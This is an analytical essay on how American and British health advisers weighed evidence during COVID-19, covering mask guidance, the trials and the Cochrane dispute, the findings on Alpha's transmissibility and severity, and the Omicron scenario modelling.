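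CDC also reasoned from SARS and MERS. People with SARS rarely infected others before they felt ill, so masks for the sick addressed most of the risk.

### Spread before symptoms

In mid-March 2020 Xi He and colleagues, working in Guangzhou and Hong Kong, posted a preprint suggesting that people could spread COVID-19 before they had symptoms. They studied 77 pairs of patients in which one had infected the other, and estimated when each infection happened from the dates both people fell ill and roughly how long the virus takes to cause symptoms. For example, if symptoms take about five days to appear and the second person fell ill three days after the first, the infection probably happened two days before the first person had symptoms. The journal version, *Temporal Dynamics in Viral Shedding and Transmissibility of COVID-19* (2020), came out on 15 April and estimated that 44% of infections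 happened before the first person had symptoms.

The team had given its data to the WHO in advance. Gabriel Leung, a co-author, told Watson that they "completely changed quarantine and contact tracing policies" in many countries.

Their part in American mask policy is less clear. CDC's *Recommendation Regarding the Use of Cloth Face Coverings*, issued on 3 April, lists seven recent studies but not the preprint. Five were in journals and two in CDC's own weekly report, which the agency clears internally. In a 30 March interview, carried in Michigan Public's *CDC Director On Models For The Months To Come* (2020), CDC's director, Robert Redfield, had said that people shed the virus for up to 48 hours before symptoms. He may have had the preprint in mind, but Singapore's case reports also indicated that people could spread the virus before symptoms. In *Presymptomatic Transmission of SARS-CoV-2*,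 one of the seven studies, Wei, Li and colleagues (2020) attributed 10 of Singapore's 157 locally acquired cases (6.4%) to people who had no symptoms yet. The share is low partly because they counted only cases with no other likely source.

The studies CDC cited were mostly journal articles. The first on its list was a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* about a woman from Shanghai who had infected a business contact in Germany while apparently free of symptoms. Its authors had not spoken to her before publication. *Science* reported in early February that German health officials had spoken to her and learned that she had felt mildly ill. CDC was still citing the letter two months later.

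The paper by He and colleagues also contained a mistake that the journal's referees had missed. Ashcroft, Huisman and colleagues (2020) reported it in July in a preprint, *COVID-19 infectivity profile correction*. The calculation had dropped two data points without warning, and once Ashcroft and colleagues restored them, the finding that people become infectious 2.3 days before symptoms no longer held. He and colleagues published a correction on 7 August. The estimated start of infectiousness moved much earlier, although hardly any transmission happened that early. The 44% estimate still held, and the case for masks had never depended on the exact day infectiousness began.

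The guidance depended on masks working, and none of CDC's seven studies had tested that. That same week, *Science Weekly* (2020), from the public health organization Resolve to Save Lives, reported no new strong evidence that cloth masks were useful. CDC had inferred that they would help, because people without symptoms spread the virus in droplets and cloth catches some droplets. This was reasonable, but nobody knew how large the benefit would be. The announcement was also muddled. Adams admitted that the guidance had confused people, and President Trump said "I won't be doing it personally", according to Live Science's *Everyone should wear face 'masks' in public, CDC now recommends*.

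### The slower British route

NERVTAG considered much the same evidence ten days later and reached the opposite conclusion. In *Face mask use in the community* (2020), its members cited He's work for the estimate that up to 40% of infectiousness might come before symptoms, but they did not recommend universal masks. They were sceptical of the preprints on masks. One compared 49 countries and found fewer diagnosed cases per head where governments advocated masks, but NERVTAG gave it little weight because those countries also differed in other ways. The group was equally sceptical of a journal article that modelled large benefits, noting that the predicted effect was bigger than vaccination achieves against flu.

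SAGE was slightly more favourable. On 14 April its members judged the evidence weak but "probably marginally in favour of a small effect", according to the *SAGE 25 minutes* (2020), and asked for a shorter paper for ministers. A week later they advised recommending cloth masks for short periods in enclosed spaces where people could not keep their distance. The *SAGE 27 minutes* (2020) describe the likely effect as "small but not zero". SAGE later had a line added saying it would be unreasonable to claim a large benefit.

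Scotland issued voluntary advice along these lines on 28 April. England advised face coverings on 11 May, then made them compulsory on public transport from 15 June, in shops from 24 July and in more indoor places from 8 August. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, in *The UK response to covid-19* (2021), criticized the government for taking two months to adopt SAGE's recommendation. Those two months run to the first legal requirement. England's voluntary advice, which was closer to what SAGE had proposed, came 20 days after the recommendation, which SAGE had meant for the period when lockdown eased.

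Matt Hancock, the health secretary, told the committee that the change was a "classic example" of responding to new scientific evidence. It's hard to see what evidence he meant. Antonio Lazzarino, an epidemiologist at University College London, told the Science Media Centre shortly before the rule for shops that the evidence was extremely weak and had not changed in weeks. But shops were now open and masks were less scarce. Devi Sridhar, of the University of Edinburgh, blamed the scientists too. She said in Research Professional News' *Sage minutes reveal ‘lack of urgency, need for transparency’* that they had held academic debates suited to normal times, even though delay was itself a decision.

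### The precautionary argument

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, and four colleagues made the best-known case for acting without trials. *The BMJ* published *Face masks for the public during the covid-19 crisis* (Greenhalgh, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) on 9 April, without external peer review. They argued from these premises:

- COVID-19 was killing many people, and there was no vaccine or treatment.
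- People could pass it on before they knew they were ill.
- Masks might block some of that spread.
- Even a small reduction in spread could save many lives.
- Masks were cheap and did little harm.

The debate was mostly about whether masks worked and what downsides they had. Few participants disputed that the virus was dangerous or that people could spread it before they had symptoms.

In their preprint *Face masks for the public during Covid-19*, Martin, Hanna and Dingwall called the proposal premature and stressed that trials had not found a benefit. Greenhalgh (2020), in *Face coverings for the public*, replied that nearly all those trials had tested whether a mask protects its wearer, whereas her question was whether it protects other people. She was right about most of the trials, but her reply left no direct trial evidence for or against masks, and some of her other evidence was weak.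 She noted that transmission had fallen in every country that adopted masks as national policy, but many of those countries had introduced other restrictions at around the same time.

The premise about small effects is sound when an epidemic is near the point where each case infects one other person. If each case infects 1.1 others, 100 cases become about 259 after ten rounds of infection. A 10% cut in transmission lowers 1.1 to 0.99, and the same 100 cases become about 90. When each case infects 2.4 others, a 10% cut only slows the growth.

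Greenhalgh also cited a model in which the epidemic would stop if 60% of people wore masks that were 60% effective. If masks only catch what the wearer breathes out, transmission falls by 36%, which lowers the reproduction number from 2.4 to 1.5. To get it below 1 and stop the epidemic, masks must protect the wearer equally well, which cuts the remaining transmission by 36% and gives 0.98. The model therefore depended on protecting the wearer, which Greenhalgh had set aside as a different question.

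Martin and his co-authors warned in *Urgency and uncertainty* (2020), a letter to *The BMJ*, that people would use masks badly, that cloth was worse than medical masks, and that wearers might feel safe and relax other precautions. Lazzarino, Steptoe and colleagues (2020) raised possible side effects in another letter. Greenhalgh answered that a recent review had found that mask wearers rarely relaxed other precautions, and that in Hong Kong surveys, people who wore masks also reported more hand-washing and distancing. She conceded that such self-reports were weak evidence. SAGE's behavioural science group, SPI-B, allowed in *The use of facemasks in a community setting* (2020) that masks could lead people to take either more or fewer other precautions.

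Martin's group also objected that precaution normally means being careful about introducing something new. Greenhalgh thought it applied equally to a harm already under way. Both uses are reasonable, so the principle cannot settle the matter, and governments had to weigh likely drawbacks against likely benefits. That comparison clearly favoured voluntary advice to wear a cloth mask in a crowded shop in April 2020. It is much less clear for fines, or for masking small children all day at school after adults had been vaccinated, because the drawbacks were greater and the danger lower.

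### CDC's field studies

After it recommended masks, CDC began publishing evidence for them. In May 2020, two hairdressers in Springfield, Missouri, kept working while they had symptoms of COVID-19. They saw 139 clients, and they and nearly all the clients wore masks. That July, Joshua Hendrix and colleagues wrote in CDC's weekly report that no client was known to have fallen ill and that all 67 who agreed to a test were negative.

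This was encouraging, but it could not show that the masks were responsible. The study had no unmasked salon for comparison, and more than half of the clients were never tested. Finding no infections among the 67 who were tested is compatible with a true risk of about 5%, and brief contacts without masks often carried a lower risk than that. Redfield nevertheless cited the salon in a journal editorial calling for universal masking. In September he told a Senate committee that a mask was "more guaranteed" to protect him than a vaccine, a claim that no study supported.

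CDC's Arizona study had a comparison group, but a poor one. Megan Jehn and colleagues examined 999 schools in two counties at the start of the 2021 school year. Outbreaks occurred in 16 of the 210 schools that required masks from the start (8%) and in 113 of the 480 that never did (24%). After adjustment, the odds of an outbreak were 3.5 times as high without a requirement (confidence interval 1.8 to 6.9). Rochelle Walensky, by then CDC's director, repeatedly quoted the 3.5 figure.

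David Zweig challenged the study in *The Atlantic* that December. Schools had opened on different dates, so some had more time to record an outbreak. The researchers had no vaccination rates for individual schools, and families in districts that required masks may also have been more cautious in other ways. Noah Haber, a specialist in study methods, told Zweig that the research was too unreliable to have entered public debate. That seems harsh for a quick report on an unsettled question, but fair for a number that the director used as if it measured the effect of masks. CDC had published a companion study of counties on the same day as the school study. When Ambarish Chandra and Tracy Beth Høeg extended the county analysis to more counties and later weeks, the association between mask rules and fewer childhood cases disappeared.

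### The randomized trials

Three trials tested masks in the community after the pandemic began. Henning Bundgaard and colleagues ran one in Denmark, Jason Abaluck and colleagues one in Bangladesh, and Runar Solberg and colleagues one in Norway.

| Trial | What people were assigned | Main outcome, masks against no masks | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, spring 2020 | 6,024 adults: surgical masks outside the home for a month, or none | Infection: 1.8% against 2.1% | 0.82 (0.54–1.23) |
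| Bangladesh, 2020–21 | 600 villages, 342,183 adults: free masks and promotion, or neither | Symptoms and antibodies: 0.68% against 0.76% | 0.91 (0.82–1.00) |
| Norway, early 2023 | 4,647 adults: surgical masks in public for 14 days, or none | Self-reported respiratory symptoms: 8.9% against 12.2% | 0.71 (0.58–0.87) |

The Danish trial could not show that masks did not work, although newspapers reported that it had. Bundgaard and colleagues had planned it to detect a halving of infections, and their confidence interval includes nearly that much benefit as well as some harm. They would have needed about 146,000 people to detect a 10% reduction under the same conditions. The trial also tested only whether masks protected the wearer, at a time when few other Danes wore them. Participants had finished by early June, but a journal did not publish the results until 18 November, after England had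 introduced all of the rules described above. Publishing an inconclusive result earlier would probably not have changed those rules, but ministers might have described the evidence more carefully.

Abaluck and colleagues released their results on 1 September 2021, three months before *Science* published them. Their trial could detect whether masks protected people other than the wearer, because they assigned whole villages. Promotion raised mask-wearing from 13% to 42%, so the 9% reduction is the effect of about three more people in ten wearing a mask. The reduction was 11% in villages given surgical masks, while the result for cloth masks was too uncertain to show whether they helped. Distancing also increased in the villages with promotion, so masks may not account for the whole reduction.

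Maria Chikina, Wesley Pegden and Benjamin Recht found a bigger problem in the data the team released. The number of confirmed cases was almost the same in both groups, 1,086 with mask promotion and 1,106 without. The rate was lower with promotion because field staff had enrolled about 9% more people in those villages. If they enrolled more because the villages happened to be larger, the reduction is real. But the staff knew which villages were getting masks. If they tried harder there, and so enrolled more people who were unlikely to report symptoms, they could have produced a 9% reduction even if masks had no effect. The trial is still the best evidence on masks in a community, but its result is less certain than the confidence interval suggests.

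The Norwegian result looks strongest, but participants knew whether they were wearing masks when they reported a runny nose or a cough, which could have biased their answers. Solberg and colleagues found no difference in reported COVID-19, but the confidence interval was too wide to support a firm conclusion.

### Provincetown and the reversal of 2021

On 13 May 2021 CDC told fully vaccinated people that they could stop wearing masks in most indoor places. The vaccine trials and several large studies of vaccinated people were public by then. Another study, in which two doses were 94% effective against symptomatic illness in health workers, appeared in CDC's weekly report the next day. The published evidence supported the change for the variants then common in the United States, but officials could learn little from it about Delta, which was already spreading in India and Britain. The advice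 also relied on unvaccinated people to keep their masks on, and shops had no practical way of telling who was vaccinated.

CDC reversed its guidance on 27 July and advised vaccinated people to wear masks indoors wherever transmission was substantial or high. Walensky cited new data from outbreak investigations but did not release them. The main outbreak had followed crowded summer events in Provincetown, Massachusetts. The *Washington Post* published leaked CDC slides on 29 July, and CDC published its report on 30 July. For three days, the public could not check the main reason for a national policy change, which was worse than acting on a preprint because outsiders can read a preprint.

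Catherine Brown and colleagues described 469 cases among Massachusetts residents in that report, 74% of them in fully vaccinated people. The 74% means little without the vaccination rate among people in Provincetown, which nobody had measured, but many readers took it to mean that the vaccines had failed. If the rate was 69%, as it was among eligible people across the state, the vaccines would seem to have done nothing, while if it was 90%, they would seem to have prevented about two-thirds of infections.

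CDC cared more about the amount of virus. Laboratories measure this by counting the cycles of copying a sample needs before the virus is detectable, and each extra cycle means roughly half as much virus. The median was 22.8 cycles for vaccinated patients and 21.5 for the others, which CDC treated as similar. This suggested that vaccinated people could spread Delta, but it did not show that they spread it as often, because the comparison left out everyone the vaccine had protected from infection. Brown and colleagues also warned that the measurement was only a rough guide. Later studies found that vaccinated people cleared the virus faster and infected fewer contacts, though the advantage was smaller with Delta than with earlier variants.

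CDC's scientific brief cited an Indian preprint on infections in vaccinated health workers and acknowledged that the vaccines were not authorized in the United States. Republican critics raised the same point about the vaccine, but they also said that the preprint had failed peer review and that CDC had based the reversal on it. The preprint was still under review, and *Nature* published it in September. CDC cited it as supporting evidence, while Walensky pointed to the American outbreak data. A stronger objection was that no outsider had seen those data.

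### The Cochrane dispute

In January 2023 Tom Jefferson and colleagues updated a Cochrane review of physical measures against respiratory viruses. They concluded that wearing masks in the community "probably makes little or no difference". The pooled risk ratio was 0.95 (0.84 to 1.09) for flu-like or COVID-like illness and 1.01 (0.72 to 1.42) for laboratory-confirmed flu or COVID-19. Most of the trials predated COVID-19, and many participants did not wear their masks consistently.

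Jefferson went further in an interview, saying of masks that there was "just no evidence that they make any difference". A *New York Times* columnist then wrote that mask mandates had done nothing. On 10 March Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, called the claim that "masks don't work" a misleading reading of the review. She said the review had examined whether promoting masks slows the spread of viruses, its results were inconclusive, and its summary should have been clearer.

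Her description fits the numbers better than Jefferson's, because an interval from 0.72 to 1.42 is too wide to establish "little or no difference". But his critics sometimes wrote as if the trials' weaknesses were evidence that masks worked. The review does count against the claim that promoting masks produces a large reduction in illness, since even the favourable end of the first interval is only a 16% reduction.

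The two sides still disagreed after peer review. A Royal Society report in August 2023 gave more weight to observational studies and concluded that masks and mask mandates had generally reduced transmission. Greenhalgh and another group of colleagues reached a similar view in a long 2024 review, arguing that trials in which people wore masks only some of the time understate the effect of consistent use. This is probably true, but a government can promote masks and cannot make people wear them well, so the smaller effect is the one that matters for policy.

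### Advice on a small and uncertain effect

Waiting for proof that masks worked would have been a mistake in 2020. Bundgaard's trial would have needed about thirty times as many participants to detect a 10% benefit, and no government could have organized a trial that large in the time available. Officials can reasonably recommend a measure on indirect evidence when it is cheap, easy to stop and plausibly useful.

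Officials who recommend masks should describe them as SAGE did, as likely to have a small effect. American officials called masks useless in February and more certain to protect people than a vaccine in September, though no good trial had been published in between. People who noticed had reason to doubt the next announcement. Officials should also be open about motives other than effectiveness, such as saving supplies for hospitals.

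Mask mandates need a stronger justification than mask advice, and introducing them gives governments a chance to gather the evidence. For two years, governments introduced mask rules district by district and school by school. Where they were going to phase a rule in anyway, they could have chosen at random which places went first and compared infections over the following weeks. That would have measured the effect of the rule itself, at little extra cost. Instead, the CDC was left comparing Arizona schools that had chosen their own policies.

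## UK advice on the Alpha and Omicron variants

Boris Johnson changed national rules because of a variant before the main data were published, as Walensky later did. On 19 December 2020 he cancelled Christmas gatherings across much of south-east England, a day after NERVTAG reviewed new figures on the variant later named Alpha. A year later, modellers warned that the Omicron variant could put 10,000 people a day in hospital in England, but ministers decided not to add to the measures already in place.

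### What NERVTAG saw on 18 December

Public Health England (PHE), then the national public health agency, found the variant while investigating why cases in Kent kept rising during the November lockdown. By 17 December SAGE knew that the variant made up a growing share of positive tests at a large laboratory in Milton Keynes. But the extent of any increase in transmissibility was "not yet known", according to the *SAGE 73 minutes* (2021). SAGE asked NERVTAG to review the latest evidence on 18 December.

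In its summary of that meeting, NERVTAG (2020) listed four results:

- Genetic sequences suggested that the variant was growing 71% faster than others (confidence interval 67% to 75%).
- Comparisons between the variant's presence and the reproduction number, R, suggested that it added between 0.39 and 0.93 to R.
- Laboratories detected the virus about two copying cycles sooner in samples with the variant, which means roughly four times as much virus.
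- The amount of genetic material read during sequencing suggested about three times as much virus.

The two results on viral load were the weaker half of this evidence. When an outbreak is growing fast, a larger share of the people tested have only recently been infected, and recently infected people tend to carry more virus. The variant's rapid growth could therefore have caused the high viral loads, rather than the reverse. NERVTAG noted that such measurements shift with the state of the epidemic.

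A variant can also spread by luck. In the summer of 2020, when there were few cases, a variant that holidaymakers brought back from Spain became common in Britain without any clear biological advantage. NERVTAG thought luck was a poor explanation for Alpha, which had taken over while many other infections were circulating and had grown exponentially during a lockdown. Its members had "moderate confidence" that Alpha was substantially more transmissible. They drew no conclusion about severity. They knew of four deaths in around 1,000 cases, but had no comparable figure for other variants.

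Johnson announced new restrictions the following afternoon, three days after saying that cancelling Christmas would be "frankly inhuman". London and much of the South East and East of England went into a new "Tier 4", which banned most indoor mixing between households. The rest of England got one day of relaxed rules at Christmas instead of five. He told the public that the variant might be up to 70% more transmissible, which was a little misleading because 71% was one method's central estimate, not an upper limit.

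### From moderate to high confidence

NERVTAG met again on 21 December, this time with modellers from SPI-M-O. Researchers could now track Alpha through ordinary test results without waiting for sequencing. Some laboratories tested for three of the virus's genes, and a mutation in Alpha made the test for one of them, the S gene, fail. In Milton Keynes, 97% of the sequenced samples with this failure were Alpha.

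Three universities presented estimates, which NERVTAG (2020) set out in its note of the meeting.

| Team | Method | Estimate for Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh | Growth inferred from sequences in Kent and London | R of 1.57 or 1.72, depending on the period used |
| Imperial | Alpha's share of all sequences over time | 71% faster growth per generation of 6.5 days (67%–75%) |
| Imperial | Weekly growth in tests with and without the S-gene failure | 47% more transmissible (34%–59%) |
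| London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine | Model fitted to infections, admissions and deaths in three regions | 56% more transmissible (50%–74%) |

Imperial's two intervals do not overlap, even though the same team produced both. The choice of method affected the estimates more than chance did, and the range of 67% to 75% made the first estimate look far more precise than it was.

The difference hardly affected the decision, though. Suppose existing restrictions kept R for other variants at 0.9, so their cases were falling. If Alpha was 47% more transmissible, its R would be 0.9 × 1.47 = 1.32. If it was 71% more transmissible, its R would be 1.54. Either way, Alpha cases would keep growing under restrictions that reduced cases of the other variants. NERVTAG said it had "high confidence" that Alpha could spread faster, but that the size of the advantage was uncertain and its cause unclear.

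Later papers supported both judgements. Nicholas Davies and colleagues, from the London School's team, estimated in *Science* in March 2021 that Alpha's reproduction number was 43% to 90% higher. Erik Volz and colleagues at Imperial put the advantage at 50% to 100% in *Nature*. Three months of further work and peer review had not narrowed the range estimated before Christmas.

Neil Ferguson of Imperial and John Edmunds of the London School sat on NERVTAG, so they were helping to assess their own teams' work, which a journal would not normally allow. But the three teams used different methods, and several people at the meeting were capable of finding fault with them.

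The London School's modelling also suggested that schools might have to close to keep R below 1, a result the committee described as preliminary. Many English primary schools reopened on 4 January, but Johnson closed them that evening when he announced a third national lockdown. Ministers had taken two weeks to act on the warning about schools, compared with one day for the finding about the variant, which was held with moderate confidence.

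### Whether Alpha was more deadly

In January, NERVTAG received the first signs that Alpha might also kill a larger share of the people it infected. *Note on B.1.1.7 severity* (Horby, Huntley and colleagues, 2021) summarised the results for SAGE. The ratios below compare the risk of death for people with Alpha to the risk for people with other variants.

| Source | Who was compared | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
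|---|---|---|
| London School | 1.2 million people with test results, of whom 2,583 died | 1.35 (1.08–1.68) |
| Imperial | People tested across England from November to early January | 1.36 (1.18–1.56), or 1.29 (1.07–1.54) by a second method |
| Exeter | People tested since October, matched on age, place, date and other factors | 1.91 (1.35–2.71) |
| PHE, updated 19 January | 92,207 people with Alpha and as many matched people without it | 1.65 (1.21–2.25) |
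| CO-CIN, a study of hospital patients | 32 patients with Alpha and 184 without it in one NHS trust | 0.63 (0.20–1.69) |

The agreement among the first four analyses is weaker evidence than it seems, because all four linked the same community tests to the same death records. A flaw in that data would have affected all four results, even though the teams are unlikely to have made the same calculation error. The linked data covered only about 8% of COVID-19 deaths, because just 26% of people who died had taken a community test and laboratories had S-gene results for only 30% of those.

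Horby and colleagues considered whether care home outbreaks could have produced a false result. If Alpha caused more of these outbreaks than other variants, an analysis matched only on age might compare frail residents who had Alpha with healthier people of the same age who had another variant. But the London School and Imperial found a higher risk in every age group, and care homes could not explain the increase among younger adults.

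The hospital study was very weak evidence, although it seemed to point the other way. It had only 32 Alpha patients, and its interval runs from an 80% reduction in the odds of death to a 69% increase. It also measured the risk of death only among hospital patients, and a more dangerous variant might send more people to hospital without making any given patient there more likely to die.

If Alpha caused worse illness, a larger share of infected people should have needed hospital care, but PHE had found no clear increase in admissions (an odds ratio of 1.07, with an interval of 0.86 to 1.33). Horby and colleagues acknowledged this and pointed to delays in the hospital data.

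### How PHE's ratio went from 1.00 to 1.65

PHE had earlier reported no significant difference in deaths. Its figures changed within days, and the reason is easy to get wrong.

| PHE analysis | Deaths with Alpha | Deaths with other variants | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, first count | 86 | 66 | 1.30 (0.95–1.79) |
| Only people whose full 28 days had passed | 25 | 26 | 1.00 (0.58–1.73) |
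| Everyone, updated 19 January | 104 | 65 | 1.65 (1.21–2.25) |

PHE's first ratio, 1.00, came from the only group with complete follow-up, so following the same people for longer does not explain the later rise to 1.65. Limiting the analysis to that group meant dropping more than 80% of the people in the study, which left 51 deaths. With so few deaths the interval was wide, from 0.58 to 1.73, and 1.65 lies just inside it. The first result was therefore too imprecise to show whether Alpha was deadlier.

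Longer follow-up does explain the rise from 1.30 to 1.65, which involved the same 184,414 people. When PHE linked newer death records to them, the count rose by 18 among people with Alpha and fell by one among the rest, perhaps because the update applied the 28-day limit more strictly. Eighteen deaths turned an inconclusive result into a statistically significant one. (The two groups were the same size, so the counts alone give a ratio of 1.60. Horby and colleagues do not explain the small difference.)

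In February, Challen, Brooks-Pollock and colleagues on the Exeter team posted a preprint, *Increased hazard of mortality in cases compatible with SARS-CoV-2 variant of concern*. They compared 54,906 pairs of people, one with Alpha and one without, matched on age, sex, ethnicity, deprivation, neighbourhood and test date. The two groups died at similar rates in the first 14 days after testing, but from day 15 to day 28 the death rate was 2.4 times as high with Alpha. An analysis of a fast-growing epidemic after two weeks would have missed most of this difference, because so many of the cases were recent.

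### "A realistic possibility"

Horby and colleagues concluded that there was a "realistic possibility" that Alpha carried a higher risk of death. The phrase comes from a scale British intelligence analysts use so that readers attach the same odds to the same words. It means a chance of about 40% to 50%, while "likely" means 55% to 75% and "almost certain" means at least 95%. SPI-M-O attached the scale to its own statements, but the note on Alpha gave no numbers for the phrase, so readers who didn't know the scale would have had to guess the probability.

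"Moderate confidence" describes how good the evidence is, not how likely the claim is. An adviser can think a claim is likely while having low confidence in the data behind it, and ministers needed to know both.

Johnson told the public on 22 January, the day after SAGE discussed the note, that Alpha "may be associated with a higher degree of mortality". Vallance said that of 1,000 men in their sixties who caught the older virus, about 10 would die, and that with Alpha it might be 13 or 14. He stressed how uncertain this was. Mike Tildesley, a Warwick modeller on SPI-M-O, said the next day that the announcement surprised him and that he would have waited another week or two for more data.

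Tildesley's caution was understandable, but the government handled the announcement well. It released the note the same day, and Vallance gave the absolute risk as well as a percentage. Waiting would also have risked a leak, as happened with the CDC's Provincetown findings.

On 11 February, NERVTAG upgraded its assessment, saying it was "likely" that Alpha raised the risk of both hospital admission and death. The journal papers followed in March. Challen and colleagues reported a hazard ratio of 1.64 (1.32 to 2.04), or 4.1 deaths per 1,000 detected cases instead of 2.5. *Case fatality risk of the SARS-CoV-2 variant of concern* (Grint, Wing and colleagues, 2021) also took account of people's existing illnesses, which the early analyses could not do, and reported a ratio of 1.67 (1.34 to 2.09). Davies and colleagues reported 1.61 in *Nature*.

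The missing signal also appeared in June, when Tommy Nyberg and colleagues reported in *The BMJ* that people with Alpha were 52% more likely to be admitted to hospital. Dan Frampton and colleagues found no difference in outcomes among patients in two London hospitals, where 36% of those with Alpha and 38% of others became severely ill or died. Both results fit the explanation that Horby and colleagues had offered for the CO-CIN figures.

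The January estimates from the London School and Imperial were therefore somewhat low, and Exeter's was somewhat high. It is harder to say whether "realistic possibility" was too cautious. Nearly half of the events given a 45% chance should happen, so one correct warning cannot show that the odds were wrong. All the positive results relied on one set of records, so cautious wording seems fair.

The finding changed little in practice, because England was already in lockdown and Alpha's faster spread was a much bigger threat. Suppose 1,000 people have a virus that kills 1% of those it infects, and each infects 1.1 others on average. The fifth round of infection, about a month later, would produce about 1,600 new cases and 16 deaths. If the virus were 50% deadlier, there would be 24 deaths. If it were 50% more transmissible instead, there would be about 12,200 new cases and 122 deaths.

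### How the Omicron models worked

That arithmetic strongly influenced the advice on Omicron. The UK confirmed its first cases on 27 November 2021, days after South African scientists had warned of the variant. SPI-M-O noted in its *Consensus Statement on COVID-19* (2021) of 7 December that it had caught Omicron much earlier in its spread than Alpha or Delta. The government could therefore respond sooner, but with less information.

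Teams at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine and Warwick did most of the modelling. They started from the observed growth in Omicron infections, which by mid-December 2021 were doubling about every two days, faster than in March 2020. Nobody could yet tell whether Omicron had an advantage over Delta because it was more transmissible, because it could infect people who were immune to Delta, or both.

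Each team tried several combinations of transmissibility and immune escape that fitted Omicron's growth. The London School calculated that Omicron need be only 40% to 45% more transmissible than Delta if it escaped immunity easily, but about twice as transmissible if it escaped less. Warwick assumed less escape and set Omicron's transmissibility at two to four times Delta's. SPI-M-O's *Statement on COVID-19* (2021), which the group's chairs wrote on 19 December, reports these details. Three days earlier, SAGE had found that all the plausible combinations gave broadly similar waves.

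The teams then had to estimate how many infections would lead to hospital admission, and the terminology caused problems. SPI-M-O distinguished intrinsic severity, which compares Omicron and Delta in people who are alike in every respect, including immunity, from realised severity, which compares the variants in the people each one actually infects.

A variant can look milder than another because more of the people it infects are already protected. Suppose Delta and Omicron both send to hospital 4% of the unprotected people they infect and 1% of the protected. If Delta infects 50 people from each group, 2.5 of those 100 go to hospital on average. If Omicron evades immunity and infects 20 unprotected and 80 protected people, 1.6 go to hospital. Omicron then looks 36% milder, though it is just as dangerous to any given person. If it also infects twice as many people, it puts more people in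 hospital than Delta.

The London School assumed that Omicron's intrinsic severity was the same as Delta's. Its model gave a realised severity about half of Delta's in younger people, with a smaller fall in older ones. Warwick modelled Omicron at 100%, 50%, 20% and 10% of Delta's severity. But its 100% setting also assumed that a booster would prevent 85% of severe disease from Omicron, compared with 96% from Delta. This left 15% of the risk after a booster instead of 4%, so realised severity was about double Delta's.

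"As severe as Delta" thus meant half as many admissions per infection among the young in one model and twice as many overall in the other. In slides dated 22 December, *Omicron scenarios* (Barnard, Davies and colleagues, 2021), the London School's modellers complained of "substantial confusion" about their assumption. By then they were also running a version with baseline severity at 70% of Delta's. They were right that people had misread them, but the label was a poor choice for advising a cabinet because it needed so much explanation.

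### The Plan B scenarios

On 8 December Johnson announced "Plan B", which meant working from home where possible, masks in more indoor places and COVID passes for large venues. A week later, SPI-M-O's *Consensus Statement on COVID-19* (2021) compared what might happen under Plan B with two tougher options taken from England's exit from lockdown that spring. Under Step 2, people could not mix indoors with other households, and pubs could serve only outside. Step 1 also closed non-essential shops. All the figures are daily peaks in England.

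| | New infections | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario: Plan B only | 600,000 to 2 million | 3,000 to 10,000 | 600 to 6,000 |
| Scenario: similar to Step 2 | 400,000 to 1.5 million | 3,000 to 7,000 | 500 to 3,000 |
| Scenario: similar to Step 1 | 200,000 to 1 million | 1,500 to 5,000 | 200 to 2,000 |
| What happened under Plan B | No direct count | About 2,400 | Fewer than 300 |

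SPI-M-O wrote above its figures that they were "not forecasts or predictions". The teams had assumed, among other things, that people would not change their behaviour unless the government told them to. The chairs added on 19 December that they could not say which scenarios were most likely.

The last row comes from the government's coronavirus dashboard. Admissions reached about 2,400 on 29 December, compared with just over 4,100 at the peak in January 2021. The death figures cover people who died within 28 days of a positive test, counted by date of death.

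In the same statement, SPI-M-O made one actual prediction, that it was "highly likely" England would have between 1,000 and 2,000 admissions a day by the end of the year. The true figure was around 2,000. This was easier to predict because many of the people who would be admitted had already caught the virus. On 7 December, SAGE had judged that Omicron admissions would probably peak above 1,000 to 2,000 a day without intervention, which was a better guide than the range it received a week later.

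### Why the wave was smaller

The usual explanation is that the modellers assumed Omicron was as severe as Delta and it turned out to be milder. Nyberg, Ferguson and colleagues did find, in *The Lancet* in March 2022, that people with Omicron were 59% less likely than those with Delta to be admitted to hospital and 69% less likely to die.

The assumption about severity cannot fully explain why the models overshot, because runs that assumed a milder virus were also too high. In an annex to the 19 December statement, SPI-M-O explained that the headline ranges used Warwick's runs at 20% to 50% of Delta's severity, because the 100% setting might be too pessimistic. Even at 20%, Warwick's model gave a peak of 3,000 to 9,000 admissions a day.

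Infections were probably also lower than the models projected. The Office for National Statistics estimated from random testing that 3.7 million people in England had the virus in early January. If people test positive for about ten days, there were very roughly 400,000 new infections a day, well below the 600,000 at the bottom of the Plan B range. Dividing 2,400 admissions by 400,000 infections gives 0.6%, close to the 0.5% implied by the bottom of the ranges for admissions and infections. This comparison is crude, because the ends of the ranges need not come from the same model run. Still, it suggests that overestimating infections accounted for a large part of the error.

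Severity probably does explain much of the gap in deaths. The bottom of the range had one death for every five admissions, while the real ratio was closer to one for every ten. Even the real figures overstate the harm Omicron did, since by late January about half of hospital patients with COVID-19 were mainly being treated for something else.

On 23 December 2021, SAGE discussed why infections might be lower than modelled (*SAGE 101 minutes*, 2021). People were cutting back on contacts before Christmas, and immunity could build up quickly in the social networks that Omicron reached first. Another possibility was that Omicron had a shorter generation time (the interval between one person's infection and the next) than Delta, whereas the models had assumed the two were the same.

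This matters because an epidemic can grow at the same rate whether each person infects many others at long intervals or fewer at short ones. At a growth rate of 0.4 a day, a generation time of five days implies that each case infects about 7.4 others, while three days implies about 3.3. To stop growth, people would have to cut transmission by 86% if the generation time were five days, but by only 70% if it were three. Later studies found a shorter interval for Omicron, so voluntary caution and Plan B probably had more effect than the models projected.

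### The South African evidence

Doctors in South Africa had said since late November that most of their Omicron patients were mildly ill. Critics of the British advice think SAGE should have given this more weight. The Spectator's *The Covid Inquiry is a case study in how not to learn* reports that Ferguson warned Omicron was no less deadly, and argues that Britain came very close to another lockdown as a result.

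On 7 December, SAGE had "low confidence" in the South African reports because the patients admitted so far were younger than in earlier waves, according to the *SAGE 98 minutes* (2021). Many South Africans had also already had COVID-19. On 16 December, SAGE had a better reason for doubt, recorded in *Ninety-ninth SAGE meeting on COVID-19* (2021). A preliminary analysis suggested that the new wave was milder than previous ones, but the difference in severity was smaller when researchers compared people infected with Omicron and with other variants during the same wave. This pointed to higher immunity in the population rather than a milder virus.

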